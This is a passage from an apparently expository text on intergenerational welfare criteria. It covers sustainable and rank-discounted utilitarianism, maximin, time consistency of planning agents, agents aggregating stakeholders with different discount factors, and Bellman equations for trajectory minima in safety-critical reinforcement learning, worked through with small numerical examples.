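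Unlike the sustainable rule, rank discounting satisfies finite anonymity. Swapping the 4 and the 2 in the first stream leaves its rank-discounted score at 4.61 but lowers its sustainable score from 4.63 to 4.61. The rank-discounted score stays the same even when infinitely many generations are rearranged. Like the infimum, rank discounting gives up strong Pareto in exchange, because gains above the lim inf don't count.

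Ranking generations by welfare also gives discounting a different justification. In a growing economy, later generations are richer, so sorting by welfare is the same as sorting by date, and the agent behaves just like a discounted utilitarian. But it gives later people less weight because they are better off, and would stop doing so if growth reversed. Ramsey's objection that discounting favours people merely for coming first therefore doesn't apply.

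*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) compares rank discounting with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian considers only the recipient's own welfare level, while a rank discounter considers their position among others. Rank discounting has an advantage over some egalitarian rules because it never treats harm to a better-off person as good in itself, only as less bad than the same harm to someone worse off. This advantage shrinks a little over an endless horizon, because harm to a generation that stays above the lim inf doesn't count as bad at all.

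Because the weights depend only on the order of welfare levels, small differences in welfare can lead to very large differences in weight. Suppose that a hundred generations have welfare levels of 3, 3.01, 3.02 and so on up to 3.99, and everyone later has 5. At β = 0.9, the hundredth generation gets about 0.003% of the weight of the first, although it is less than one unit better off. A prioritarian would treat the two almost alike. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the problem but also brings the rule closer to an undiscounted sum.

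### The small economy at two discount factors

In the small economy, with capital of 100, a 5% return and logarithmic welfare, a discounted utilitarian consumes a fraction 1 − β of the available output each period. Consumption therefore starts at 105(1 − β) and is multiplied by 1.05β each period. The other two criteria give this same plan if 1.05β is above 1 and constant consumption of 5 otherwise.

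| Criterion | Period 1 | Period 15 | Period 50 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, β = 0.9 | 10.5 | 4.76 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Sustainable or rank-discounted, β = 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All three, β = 0.98 | 2.1 | 3.13 | 8.52 | 35.6 |

At β = 0.9, consumption in the discounted plan is below 5 from period 15 on. To see why a sustainable discounted utilitarian rejects this plan, suppose that the first generation takes 6 and leaves each later generation with 4.95. A discounted utilitarian considers this an improvement, as good as a constant 5.05. Under the sustainable rule, the first generation's gain doesn't count because that generation is better off than the others, so this allocation is only as good as a constant 4.95.

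At β = 0.9, the agent also has no reason to go below 5 in the first period. If the first generation takes 4, everyone later can have 5.05, but this path is only as good as a constant 4.93. At β = 0.98, the same path is as good as a constant 5.03, so the sacrifice is worthwhile.

At β = 0.98, consumption in the discounted plan starts at 2.1 and grows by 2.9% a period. Because welfare never falls, the rule that sorts generations from worst off to best off leaves their order unchanged. The sustainable rule counts each generation in full because the future is always better off. Both rules therefore score this plan at its discounted sum. They score every other stream no higher than its own discounted sum, and no stream has a higher discounted sum than this plan, so the plan is also the best under both rules.

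The two protective criteria therefore differ greatly from maximin when the agent is patient. The first 31 generations consume less than 5, and the first consumes less than half the level that could be sustained forever. Below a discount factor of about 0.952, both criteria choose the maximin plan. A designer who adopts either rule must still decide how much a poor generation should give up for richer ones, and that decision is implicit in the choice of β and of how quickly welfare levels off. If welfare is −1/c instead of the logarithm of consumption c, the first generation at β = 0.98 consumes 3.56 and consumption grows by only 1.4% a period.

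### How the criteria compare across growth models

A criterion that gives sensible results in one economy may fail in another. In *Sustainable growth*, Asheim (2016) adjusts several criteria until they all recommend the same growth rate in an economy with a constant return, then changes the economy. He applies four tests. A criterion is effective if it selects a single plan that later generations would also follow, and non-wasteful if that plan is efficient. It is flexible if the growth rate responds to the economy's circumstances, and sustainable if the plan doesn't make later generations worse off than the present one.

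To illustrate his method, suppose that everyone agrees on growth of 2% when the return on capital is 5%. The discounting criteria use a discount factor of 0.98. How quickly welfare levels off depends on η, the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1%. If c is consumption, η is 1 when welfare is the logarithm of c, 2 when it is −1/c and 5 when it is −1/c⁴. Growth of 2% requires an η of about 2.46 under undiscounted utilitarianism and about 1.44 under the discounting criteria. With these values fixed, other returns lead to the following growth rates.

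| Criterion | 7% return | 5% return | 3% return | 1% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth fixed at 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | impossible |
| Undiscounted | 2.8% | 2% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Discounted | 3.3% | 2% | 0.7% | −0.7% |
| Sustainable or rank-discounted | 3.3% | 2% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Chichilnisky's | 3.3% | 2% | 0.7% | no best plan |

John Roemer's proposal, a fixed growth rate, fails the flexibility test, and it selects no plan when the return is too low. Chichilnisky's criterion agrees with discounting as long as the discounted plan grows without limit, because the long-run term is then at its maximum. Once the discounted plan stops growing, the endless postponement begins and no plan is best. At a 1% return, only the undiscounted, sustainable and rank-discounted criteria pass all four tests.

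Asheim's second economy has diminishing returns to capital, which rule out constant growth at any positive rate. If net output is k^α, where k is capital, then under the undiscounted criterion each generation saves a fraction 1/η of it, and this plan is optimal only if 1/η is below α. Otherwise the agent keeps accumulating capital that never yields enough consumption to justify the saving. With α = 0.3, η must be above 3.33, so the utility function −1/c⁴ meets the condition, but −1/c and the logarithm don't.

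A discounted utilitarian always has a best plan in this economy. The plan builds up capital if the economy starts out poor, or runs it down if the economy starts out rich, until the return on capital equals the discount rate. Running capital down leaves later generations worse off. The sustainable and rank-discounted criteria select the same plan in the poor economy but keep consumption constant in the rich one. Asheim and Mitra note the resemblance to Rawls, who wanted poor societies to save and allowed saving to stop once just institutions were secure.

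Under Chichilnisky's criterion, no plan is best here, whatever the starting stock. Asheim and Ivar Ekeland instead studied how successive generations with these preferences would behave if each anticipated the choices of the next. In the outcome they find most plausible, with a discount rate of 5% and equal weights on the two terms, consumption grows when the return on capital is above 5%, stays constant when it is between 2.5% and 5%, and falls when it is below 2.5%. The long-run term therefore protects later generations in moderately rich economies but not in very rich ones.

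The third economy, like Solow's, uses an exhaustible resource as well as capital. Discounting is never sustainable in this economy, and Chichilnisky's criterion again has no best plan. In the earlier example, where output is K^0.3 × R^0.1, the undiscounted criterion has a best plan only if η is above 4.5. Under the sustainable and rank-discounted criteria, consumption rises for a while if capital is productive enough, then stays constant forever.

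How long the growth lasts depends on the discount factor. In the same example, with 100 units each of capital and the resource, the maximin plan is optimal under the sustainable and rank-discounted criteria when the discount factor is at most about 0.992. Above that, the first generations have less so that later ones can have more.

The two criteria pass all four tests in every case, and so does one that Guillermo Calvo proposed in 1978, which applies maximin to each generation's own discounted view of the future. This is a good reason to prefer them to plain discounting in an economy that depends on exhaustible resources, but it is weaker evidence that they are the right criteria. Asheim helped to develop both, and the test of sustainability is close to the principle behind the sustainable rule. Maximin would fail only the test of flexibility in the small economy, because growth under maximin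 is zero whatever the return. Someone who thinks that poor generations should never have to sacrifice anything for richer ones would see that as a strength.

None of the four tests limits early sacrifice either. The plan that starts at 2.1 in the small economy passes all of them, though it gives the first generation less than half of the level the economy could sustain forever.

The test of wastefulness also applies only to the chosen plan, and in Asheim's economies a generation can always pass on whatever it doesn't consume. An agent that places no value on extra consumption for a well-off generation will therefore save it for someone whose welfare does count, so nothing is wasted. If saving were impossible, the agent could be wasteful. Suppose that the first generation has 6, everyone later has 4, and a crop of fruit that won't keep could raise the first generation to 8. Under both the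 sustainable and the rank-discounted criteria, the score is 4 whether or not anyone picks the fruit. A designer could break such ties with the discounted sum, but no single score for each plan could then represent the agent's ranking.

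## Whether the agent will keep to its own plan

An agent that has chosen the best plan for all time still acts one period at a time and can reconsider at every step. A plan is time-consistent if the agent judges it best today and still does in later periods. Brendon and Ellison describe time inconsistency as the agent changing its view of the best action for a given period solely because it is judging from a different date.

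The agent can reconsider its plan in two ways. It can keep using its original score for the whole history, including the past, in which case it will never strictly prefer a different plan, because neither the score nor the facts have changed. Or it can restart, applying its rule to the remaining periods as if today were period 1. Economists usually have restarting in mind, because each generation decides for itself.

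A restarting agent keeps to its plan if today's score depends only on today's welfare and tomorrow's score, and rises whenever tomorrow's score rises. Any improvement to the rest of the plan then improves the whole. The discounted sum meets this condition because it equals today's welfare plus β times tomorrow's sum. The sum of per-period minima meets it for the same reason. So does discounting for extinction risk, even if the risk changes over time, because surviving to period 10 raises the weights of all later periods in the same proportion.

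An agent whose discount rate falls with delay may not keep to its plan. Suppose the weight on year t is 1/t², and the agent can have 10 units in year 10 or 13 in year 11. In year 1, it values the 10 units at 0.1 and the 13 units at about 0.107, so it plans to wait. If it starts counting again in year 10, with that year as year 1, it values the 10 units at 10 and the 13 units at only 3.25, so it takes the 10. It would still have waited if it had kept the original weight for each calendar year.

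### The lowest level, with and without the past

Suppose an agent that maximises the trajectory minimum has just lived through a period with welfare 1. It can now have 2 in each of the next two periods, or 9 in each. If past periods count, both futures score 1, as does a future of 1 and 1, because nothing that happens later can raise the minimum. The earlier the record begins, the sooner the agent reaches this point. If it counted the famines of past centuries, almost none of its choices would affect the score.

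If only the future counts, the score is the smaller of today's welfare and tomorrow's score. Once the disaster is over, the agent prefers 9 and 9 to 2 and 2. It was indifferent between them before the disaster, so it hasn't reversed a strict preference, and at least one of the plans that were best at the start remains best throughout. The drawback is that the agent ignores who suffered earlier. If Ana had 1 in the bad period and Ben had 9, the agent is indifferent between giving Ana 2 and Ben 9 in the next period and giving Ana 9 and Ben 2.

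Counting only the future suits someone who thinks that claims belong to moments and that an agent should help whoever it still can. Counting the past suits someone judging a completed history, such as a government's record, but it gives poor guidance after a disaster. If claims belong to whole lives, the agent has to keep a running total for each person.

An agent that maximises the smallest lifetime sum can break its plans if it doesn't track what each person has already received. Suppose it gives Ana 10 and Ben 0 in period 1, intending to give Ana 0 and Ben 10 in period 2. In period 2, it could also give each of them 4. If it counts only what they receive from then on, the smallest sum is 0 under the original plan and 4 under the even split. It therefore splits evenly, and Ben ends with a lifetime sum of 4 instead of 10.

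An agent that uses leximin doesn't have to choose between the two versions of the minimum. Leximin ranks (1, 9, 9) above (1, 2, 2) even with the disaster included. Adding the same past level to two finite futures never changes how leximin ranks them, so the agent acts the same way whether or not it counts the past.

Chance makes it harder for an agent that uses the plain minimum to keep to its plan. Suppose welfare is 3 in the first period. Afterwards the agent can either have 3 for ever or take a gamble with equal chances of 10 for ever and 1 for ever. Judged over the whole trajectory, the gamble has an expected minimum of 2, because the minimum is 3 if the agent wins and 1 if it loses. The agent therefore plans to refuse it. A period later, if only the future counts, the gamble's expected minimum is 5.5 and the agent accepts. To keep to its plan, the agent has to remember the lowest level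 of welfare so far and include it in the minimum.

In growth economies without uncertainty, later generations have no reason to depart from a plain maximin plan. The second generation in the small economy inherits capital of 100, just as the first did, and again chooses 5 forever. Ha-Huy's result for diminishing returns has the same implication. If capital starts below the golden-rule level, the only best plan keeps it constant. If it starts above that level, there are many best plans, but all of them give every generation at least the golden-rule level of consumption, and a later generation can't guarantee more than that.

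Even a time-consistent agent may face a conflict about the past. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, treat one person at different dates as a series of selves. Economists often assume that the first self's utility measures the person's welfare if the selves agree about the future, but this can conflict with respecting unanimity among the selves. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and compare welfare of 10 in each of the first two periods with 1 in the first and 20 in the second. The first self is indifferent, because both add up to 19. If later selves don't care about the past, the second strictly prefers 20 to 10 and the rest are indifferent. A rule that respects unanimity should therefore choose 1 and 20, but the first self's utility is the same for both.

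The selves would all agree only if people valued past welfare more than present welfare, and valued it more the longer ago it was. Peitler and Schlag think this implausible. They instead put each self's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and add the results. If the selves don't care about the past, this gives later periods more weight, because the first self cares about the third period but the third self doesn't care about the first. With welfare equal to consumption and a discount factor of 0.9, the weights on the first three periods are 1, 1.9 and 2.71. Peitler and Schlag acknowledge that the result depends on assuming that the selves don't care about the past, and they leave that assumption for others to test.

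### A floor that each generation moves

Adding a discounted sum to the minimum loses the time consistency that each has alone, as Ha-Huy and Nguyen note about the mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion. The consequences are severe in the small economy. With logarithmic welfare, a discount factor of 0.9 and a weight of one-third on the minimum, consumption under the best plan starts at 7, falls to 4.58 and stays there.

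With this welfare function, the best plan scales with the starting stock. The first generation consumes 7% of its capital and leaves 98 units. If the second generation makes a new plan, it also consumes 7% of its capital and chooses a new floor 2% below the old one. If every later generation does the same, each plans a permanent floor that never takes effect. Consumption falls to about 3.9 by the 30th generation and keeps falling towards zero.

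At a discount factor of 0.97, the original plan holds consumption at 4.67 for 44 generations and then lets it grow by 1.9% a generation. If each generation makes a new plan, it postpones the faster growth for another 44 generations, so that growth never arrives and consumption grows by only about 0.33% a generation forever. The hundredth generation then gets about 6.5 instead of 13. This problem does not arise if the weight on the minimum is high enough for the agent to follow the maximin plan exactly. Ha-Huy and Nguyen also report that maximin over several discount factors leads to a time-consistent plan in growth economies.

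### Altruistic generations and the sawtooth

Rawls assumed that people behind the veil care about their near descendants. Kenneth Arrow in 1973 and Partha Dasgupta in 1974 combined this idea with maximin. In their models, each generation's welfare included some concern for the next few generations, and the planner maximised the welfare of the worst-off generation. The best plan had a jagged shape, which economists call the sawtooth.

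Suga and Udagawa (2007), in *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy*, state Arrow's theorem for an economy with a constant return. Each generation cares about itself and its next n − 1 successors, giving less weight to the consumption of later ones. But it discounts little enough that it would rather pass a unit on, with the return it earns, than consume it. The best plan then repeats a block of n consumption levels forever, with consumption rising within each block and dropping back at the start of the next.

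For example, suppose that in the small economy each generation's welfare is the logarithm of its own consumption plus 0.98 times the logarithm of the next generation's. Under the best plan, consumption alternates between 4.93 and 5.07. The first generation saves a little extra for the second, which consumes the gain and returns the capital stock to 100. If each generation cared about its next nine successors, with weights of 0.98, 0.98² and so on, consumption would climb from 4.43 to 5.73 over ten generations and then fall back to 4.43.

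The first generation saved so that the second could consume 5.07, but the second has no reason to follow that plan. When it applies the same rule afresh, it sees itself as the start of a new block, so it chooses to consume 4.93 and let the third generation have more.

*Intertemporal Justice* reports that Arrow doubted that the sawtooth pattern "corresponds to any intuitive idea of justice". Suga and Udagawa defend it on grounds of equality, leaving the inconsistency aside. Ordinary Hammond equity rarely applies here, because giving one generation more also pleases the earlier ones that care about it. Suga and Udagawa therefore extend the axiom to groups of neighbouring generations, favouring a transfer if the group that loses remains better off than the group that gains. Given Arrow's account of altruism, if a ranking satisfies this axiom and weak Pareto, and always has a best plan, that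 plan is the sawtooth.

Guillermo Calvo rejected that account in 1978. In Arrow's model, the first generation cares about what the second consumes but not about what the second wants for the third. Calvo assumed that each generation cares about its successor's welfare as a whole, including the successor's own altruism. Writing wₜ for the altruistic welfare of generation t,

wₜ = (1 − β)uₜ + βwₜ₊₁.

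Here wₜ is the normalised discounted sum of welfare from period t onward. Calvo's criterion is to maximise the smallest of these sums across all starting dates.

For the stream 4, 8, 2, 5, 5, 5, … with β = 0.9, the altruistic welfare of the first four generations is about 4.93, 5.03, 4.7 and 5. The score is the lowest of these, 4.7, and raising the first generation from 4 to 100 would not change it. As Asheim explains, a generation's own level matters only if that generation or an earlier one has the lowest altruistic welfare.

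An agent that follows Calvo's criterion can still reverse its choice. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and welfare in period 1 is 0 whatever the agent does. From period 2 on, the agent can have either 6 in every period, or 10 in period 2 and 4 in every period after that.

| Altruistic welfare | 0, then 6 for ever | 0, 10, then 4 for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Generation 2 | 6 | 7 |
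| Generation 3 and later | 6 | 4 |
| Lowest from period 1 on | 3 | 3.5 |
| Lowest from period 2 on | 6 | 4 |

In period 1 the agent plans 10 for the second generation and 4 for those after it, because the first generation has the lowest altruistic welfare and takes pleasure in the second generation's 10. In period 2 the first generation no longer counts. The worst off are now the generations that would have 4, so the agent switches to a steady 6. An agent that maximizes the plain minimum can't reverse its plan in this way, because under that criterion a generation's welfare doesn't depend on what happens to its successors.

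The reversal in the example occurs because the agent has only two options. Calvo proved that it disappears when the agent can choose how much to save in every period, as in standard growth models. In the small economy with logarithmic welfare and a discount factor of 0.98, the best plan is again the one that starts at 2.1 and keeps growing. The generation alive at each date has the lowest altruistic welfare, so the agent maximises that generation's discounted sum, which is a time-consistent objective. The first generation values this plan as highly as a constant 8.5.

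At a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan is constant consumption of 5. To prove this, we can average the discounted sums from all starting dates, with positive weights that turn the average into a single discounted sum at a factor of 1/1.05, or about 0.952. At that factor, no plan beats a constant 5. The lowest of the sums can't exceed their average, so no plan can give every generation higher altruistic welfare than a constant 5 does. The next generation inherits the same capital, so a constant 5 is its best plan too.

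The agent's best plan is not time-consistent in every economy. Leininger (1985), in *Rawls' Maximin Criterion and Time-Consistency*, found that when returns vary with the capital stock, a best plan may or may not be consistent. Asheim (1988), in *Rawlsian Intergenerational Justice as a Markov-Perfect Equilibrium in a Resource Technology*, found that Calvo's criterion is time-inconsistent in an economy with an exhaustible resource, though only for some starting stocks.

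### Dropping a generation from the ranking

Rank-discounted utilitarianism reverses its rankings because a generation's weight depends on how many others are worse off. An example is a pair of streams that begin at the same welfare level, with a discount factor of 0.5.

| | 3, 1, 6, then 8 for ever | 3, 2, 3, then 8 for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Score from period 1 | 3 | 3.125 |
| Score from period 2 | 4 | 3.75 |

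In period 1 the agent prefers the stream with 2 and 3. The generation at 6 in the other stream has two generations below it, so its weight is a quarter of that of the worst off. Once the first generation is past, only one generation remains below it and its relative weight doubles, which reverses the agent's preference. The agent could prevent this by keeping past generations in the ranking.

A rule that reverses its ranking of some pairs of streams can often still select a plan that every generation will follow. In the growth models that Asheim studied, welfare never falls along the best rank-discounted plan, so each generation that passes was the worst off or tied for worst. Removing that generation multiplies the weights of all the others by the same factor.

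Chichilnisky's criterion has a more damaging problem, because an agent that follows it can plan a sacrifice and later refuse to make it. The criterion gives a fixed weight to the long-run level and discounts everything before it. Suppose the two parts have equal weights, the discount factor is 0.9, and a sacrifice in period 11 would lower discounted welfare from then on by 2 and raise the long-run level by 1. In period 1, the loss counts for only 0.9¹⁰ × 2, or about 0.7, against a gain of 1, so the agent plans the sacrifice. In period 11, the loss counts for 2 against the same gain of 1, so the agent refuses.

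In the small economy, this criterion always favours a later recovery of the capital stock. If an agent settles for a recovery in period 100 but restarts its planning when that period arrives, it finds that waiting another hundred periods would be better. The same thing happens each time it restarts, so the recovery never begins.

Sustainable discounted utilitarianism avoids reversals because its score today depends only on today's welfare and tomorrow's score, and always rises with tomorrow's score. This holds even though the rule sometimes gives the present no weight. Of the three criteria that passed all of Asheim's tests, it is the only one that is time-consistent for every choice an agent might face. This is an advantage for a designer who doesn't know what those choices will be.

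### Planning around one's successors

An agent that expects to change its mind can plan for this. In what Asheim calls sophisticated planning, the agent treats its later selves, or later generations, as separate decision-makers, each choosing the best action given what its successors will do. If no decision-maker wants to depart from a plan, the plan is an equilibrium and the agent can rely on it.

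This solves the problem with Calvo's criterion in the exhaustible-resource economy. For the starting stocks that cause the problem, equilibrium consumption rises for a while and then stays constant forever. The first generation on the constant stretch would like its successor to consume more, because the return over the next period is still high. But the successor would share any extra savings with its own descendants, and returns fall over time. Knowing this, the first generation decides that saving more isn't worth the sacrifice. Asheim (1988) shows that, under a further assumption, this outcome is nearly always the only equilibrium.

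Asheim and Ekeland (2016) applied the same approach to Chichilnisky's criterion. The approach gives an outcome in the standard growth model, where the criterion has no best plan, but that outcome does not protect later generations in very rich economies.

A consistent equilibrium can still have a terrible outcome. In Dasgupta's version, each generation chooses its saving rate while taking the next generation's rate as given. Simmons (1975), in *Intertemporal Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, observes that the resulting equilibrium may not be Pareto efficient. Suppose each generation in the small economy again cares about its own consumption and, with a weight of 0.98, its immediate successor's. In equilibrium, each generation consumes just over half of the available output. The first generation gets 53, the second 27.6 and the tenth about 0.15, although consumption could have alternated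 between 4.93 and 5.07.

Everyone would gain if the first generation saved slightly more and the second consumed most of the extra. The first generation is nearly indifferent about saving a little more and would enjoy seeing the second consume more. The second and all later generations would have more. But the first generation can't make the second consume a larger share of its output, so the improvement doesn't happen.

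Finding equilibria is also harder than finding a best plan, because a single Bellman equation is no longer enough. *Dynastic preferences, recursive utility and time consistency* (Balbus, Reffett and Woźny, 2023) gives a method for families with many kinds of altruism. The method repeatedly narrows sets of candidate solutions until it has found all the equilibria of a certain type. An agent may then have several consistent plans and need some further reason to choose among them.

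Brendon and Ellison instead propose choosing a policy behind a veil of ignorance about when it will begin. The decision-maker then can't favour the starting date, because it doesn't know which date that is. This removes the source of the disagreement, but only if later decision-makers accept the veil too.

### Stakeholders who discount differently

An agent can become inconsistent even if each of its stakeholders is consistent. Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5, and the agent maximises the sum of their discounted payoffs. It can give each of them 10 in period 3 or 13 in period 4. From period 1, the earlier payoff is worth 10 × (0.81 + 0.25) = 10.6 and the later one 13 × (0.729 + 0.125) = 11.1, so the agent plans to wait. If it restarts in period 3, the earlier payoff is worth 20 and the later one 13 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 18.2, so it takes the 10.

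The agent is more patient about distant choices than about immediate ones because Ben's impatience matters less and less at long delays. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that if people discount at different constant rates, any rule for combining their preferences that respects unanimity and doesn't simply follow one person is time-inconsistent when the group reapplies it at each date.

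One response is to impose a common discount factor, such as 0.7, but the agent then overrides unanimous preferences. For example, the agent might have to choose between giving Ana 8 now and giving her 10 next period, with nothing for Ben either way. Ana would rather wait, but the agent gives her the 8 because it counts the later 10 as only 7.

Alternatively, the agent can keep the weights it started with. By period 11, Ana's weight is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and Ben's is about 0.001. The agent never reverses a choice, but it now counts a unit for Ana about 357 times as much as a unit for Ben, even though Ben still wants things as much as he did at the start. Stéphane Zuber showed in 2011 that a social ranking that respects unanimity can be time-consistent and ignore the past only if it is a weighted sum of people's utilities, each of which is itself a sum over periods. If the ranking must also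 be the same at every date, everyone must have the same constant discount rate.

This matters for designing artificial agents, which usually get a reward that depends only on the current state and action. As *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* reports, the computer scientist Silviu Pitis proved in 2023 that such a reward can't represent a combination of objectives with different time preferences, so the reward has to depend on history as well. In Ana and Ben's case, the only history needed is the number of periods elapsed, which determines both of their weights.

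*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* gives an algorithm for finding the best strategy with such a counter. Its main example is a hotel that Alice and Bob own together. If they leave it as it is, each earns $3 million a year. If they expand it, each pays $1 million that year and earns $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives their discounted payoffs in millions.

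| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14 |
| Never | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob would never expand, but the agent maximises the total by waiting exactly two years.

The algorithm begins with the distant future, where the most patient person's weight far exceeds everyone else's. The agent therefore first finds the strategy that is best for that person, breaking ties in favour of the next most patient, and so on. Here the long-run strategy is to expand. The agent then calculates what each person would gain or lose by departing from it for one step. If the agent delays expansion by a year, Alice loses 0.67 and Bob gains 1.67, a net gain of 1. A year later, discounting has reduced these amounts to 0.44 and 0.56, a net gain of 0.11. After two years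 Alice's loss of 0.30 exceeds Bob's gain of 0.19, so the agent stops waiting. The total is 13 + 1 + 0.11, or 14.11. In larger problems the agent works backwards from the step after which no departure can increase the total.

The agent can't do as well without the counter. If it must always act the same way in the same state, its best total is 13.5, which it gets by never expanding. Randomising, by continuing unchanged with probability 3/4 each year, raises the expected total to 13.67. Ruling out the counter doesn't make the problem easier either. Deciding whether any strategy without a counter reaches a given total is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

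The counter also makes the agent keep to its plan. After two years the hotel is in the same state as at the start, so an agent that restarts will decide to wait two more years, then another two, and will never expand. Sophisticated planning doesn't help, because expanding now is worth 13 to an agent that restarts, while any delay, even an endless one, is worth at least 13.5. Every later self therefore prefers to delay, whatever its successors will do.

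The result also depends on how the agent compares Alice's payoffs with Bob's. Simply adding up each person's discounted payoffs favours patient people, because a steady $1 million a year adds up to $3 million for Alice and only $1.5 million for Bob. If the agent multiplies each person's sum by 1 minus their discount factor, so that a steady income counts the same for both, the best wait is three years instead of two, but Alice's preferences still prevail in the end.

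The algorithm is fast as long as the discount factors aren't too close together. In tests on random problems with two people and up to 2,000 states, its running time grew in proportion to the number of states. But if the two people's discount factors are 100/199 and 101/201, which differ by about 0.000025, the agent may have to plan 120,324 steps ahead before the more patient person's interests reliably prevail.

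## Learning and planning with a minimum under uncertainty

The hotel owners' agent could plan properly only after it added a counter to its state. An agent that maximises the expected trajectory minimum also has to add something to its state when outcomes are random. It doesn't have to when outcomes are deterministic, but its Bellman equation then has too many solutions.

### A Bellman equation for the minimum

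Suppose that each action in state s gives a known level of welfare r and leads to a known state s′. The lowest level from now on is the smaller of today's level and the lowest level from tomorrow on. If V(s) is the highest minimum the agent can achieve from s onward, then

V(s) = max over actions of min{r, V(s′)}.

If there is a last period, the agent can start there and work backwards. For the stream 6, 8, 3, 5, the values are 5 in the last period and 3 in each of the others.

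Without a last period, the equation can have more than one solution. If a state with welfare 5 repeats forever, the equation becomes V = min{5, V}, which holds for the correct value, 5, but also for every lower number. For a discounted sum with β = 0.9, the corresponding equation is V = 5 + 0.9V, and its only solution is 50.

Agents usually solve a Bellman equation by guessing the values, putting them into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Here, a guess of 100 becomes 5 after one round, but a guess of 2 stays at 2 forever. A planner that knows its world exactly can avoid this problem by starting from a very high guess. Starting high doesn't reliably protect an agent that learns its values from experience, because an estimate that falls too low by accident may never recover.

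A wrong value can also lead to a wrong choice. Suppose the agent can leave the repeating state for one that gives 3 forever. Any value from 3 to 5 now solves the equation. If the agent has settled on 3, staying and leaving look equally good, so it may give up a permanent reward of 5 for a permanent 3.

### Two repairs

One repair is to discount tomorrow's value inside the minimum, so that the agent compares r with βV(s′). Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020) proved in *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning* that the corresponding equation for a maximum has exactly one solution, and their proof carries over to a minimum. But the solution for the repeating state is 0, as it is for any steady positive stream. At β = 0.9 the equation is V = min{5, 0.9V}, which only V = 0 satisfies.

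The other repair comes from engineers who want a robot to stay out of danger indefinitely. They measure a safety margin in each state, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and maximise the lowest margin the robot will ever have. In 2019 Jaime Fernández Fisac and co-authors proposed an equation that mixes the current level with the minimum:

V(s) = (1 − β)r + β min{r, V(s′)},

where r now depends only on the state and the agent chooses the action that makes V(s′) highest. For the repeating state this is V = 0.5 + 0.9 min{5, V}. If V is 5 or more, the right side is exactly 5. If V is less than 5, then V = 0.5 + 0.9V, which again gives 5. So 5 is the only solution.

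The equation has a single solution because it is a contraction, meaning that each round of substitution brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. The best values available tomorrow also differ by at most d. Taking the minimum of each with the same r can't widen the gap, and multiplying by β shrinks it to at most βd. The term (1 − β)r is the same for both guesses, so it cancels. Substitution leaves a solution unchanged, so two different solutions would stay the same distance apart, which is impossible if the gap shrinks. At β = 0.9 the gap falls below 1% of its original size after 44 rounds. In the original equation β is effectively 1, so the gap may not shrink.

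The drawback is that the agent gives less weight to distant disasters. The table shows the value of a stream that is 5 in every period except one, when it is 1.

| Discount factor | Bad period is the 10th | Bad period is the 50th |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.45 | 4.98 |
| 0.99 | 1.35 | 2.56 |
| 0.999 | 1.04 | 1.19 |

The true minimum is 1 in every case. For a robot, the sign of the value matters most, because a negative margin means failure. If the margin were −1 in the tenth period, the value would be about 2.7 at β = 0.9 and −0.5 at β = 0.99, so the lower discount factor would make a robot that will fail look safe. Designers who use the equation therefore need a discount factor close to 1. An agent that protects the worst-off period needs this even more, because it has to know how low welfare will fall, not just whether it will fall below zero.

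### Rewards above a safety floor

A robot that only maximises its safety margin has no reason to do anything useful. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine the safety-control equation with an ordinary sum of rewards. Fisac is one of the authors. Leaving out some detail, their joint value Q for an action satisfies

Q = (1 − β) min{r, g} + β min{r + Q′, S},

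where r is now the reward for the task, g is the safety margin, Q′ is the expected joint value from the next period on, and S is the safety value of the agent's own policy. The agent adds up rewards in the usual way, but S caps the total. An action that leads to danger has a negative S, so no amount of reward can make it attractive.

The cap could also take effect when the agent is safe. To prevent this, the designer multiplies the safety margin by a large number K. Rao and colleagues show that a K of (2 − β)R/((1 − β)δ) is enough, where R is the highest reward per period and δ is the smallest safety value that any safe policy has in a safe state. With β = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, K is 1,010.

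Each of the two equations is a contraction if the other value is held fixed, but the agent has to learn both at once. S depends on the agent's policy, the policy depends on Q, and Q depends on S. A tiny change in Q can switch the best action and make S jump. The agent therefore updates S quickly and Q slowly, so that S is close to its correct value for the current policy whenever Q changes. Rao and colleagues prove that the agent ends up with the highest return any safe policy can achieve, provided the world has finitely many states and several further assumptions hold.

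They tested a neural-network version on 11 simulated robot tasks in which an adversary disturbs the robot. The guarantee no longer strictly holds for this version, but on every task its average safety cost over 1,500 test runs was at most 0.03. On a one-legged hopping robot, its average reward was 3,267, compared with 1,374 for the best of four alternatives. On a two-legged walker, one alternative earned a higher reward, 3,963 against 2,870, but its average safety cost was 0.25.

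This kind of objective resembles the mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion, except that the designer fixes the floor in advance. In the small economy with a floor of 4, the safe states are those with capital of at least 80, since 80 units yield 4 a period. An impatient agent would run capital down from 100 to 80 and then stop. Every later generation would face the same floor, so none would have a reason to lower it, as later generations do under the mixed criterion. However, the method doesn't provide a way to choose the floor. It also requires a precise safety margin and full knowledge of the current state, which Rao and colleagues acknowledge are hard to obtain outside simulations.

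### Before or after the uncertainty resolves

When outcomes are uncertain, we have to decide whether to average across outcomes first or take the minimum across periods first. Here are three prospects, each covering two periods.

| Prospect | Minimum of expectations | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|
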